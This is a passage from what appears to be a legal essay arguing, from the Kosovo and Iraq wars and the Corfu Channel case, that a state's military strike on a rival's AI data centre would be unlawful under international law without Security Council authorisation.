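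Opponents answered that the Council had permitted a war over Kuwait, which had ended, and that the ceasefire was with the Council, so only the Council could declare it over. They also relied on assurances from the American and British ambassadors that Resolution 1441 contained no "automaticity". In early 2003 Britain, Spain and the United States sought a further resolution, then abandoned it when France promised to vote no and they could not find nine votes. Seeking it weakened their claim that they did not need it. The better view is that the invasion was unlawful. Secretary-General Annan said so in 2004, and a Dutch commission of inquiry reached much the same conclusion in 2010.

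Neither war supports the claim about deadlock. NATO governments cited an emergency to justify intervening in Kosovo, and the countries that invaded Iraq relied on the Council's own resolutions. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, suggested in 2003 that an unreasonable veto might not count, but his attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised him that there was no legal basis for requiring a veto to be reasonable. The ICJ rejected a related argument in 1949, after British warships swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. It held that a right of intervention had no place in international law, whatever the "present defects in international organization".

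The case for attacking a data centre would be weaker than the case for war in either Kosovo or Iraq. In Kosovo people were already dying and fleeing, whereas the attacker here would be acting on a forecast that many governments dispute. The argument for the Iraq war relied on reviving an earlier Council authorisation of force, and the Council has never authorised force over AI. If the Council adopted the model resolution, the paragraph ruling out force would block that argument too.

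International law might not stop a determined government. No court ordered NATO to pay compensation for its bombing campaign over Kosovo, and the Council never imposed sanctions over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A permanent member that bombed a rival's data centre could veto any Council resolution condemning the attack. The General Assembly could still condemn it. In 1983, the Assembly condemned the American invasion of Grenada after the United States vetoed a critical Council resolution, but American troops were already on the island.
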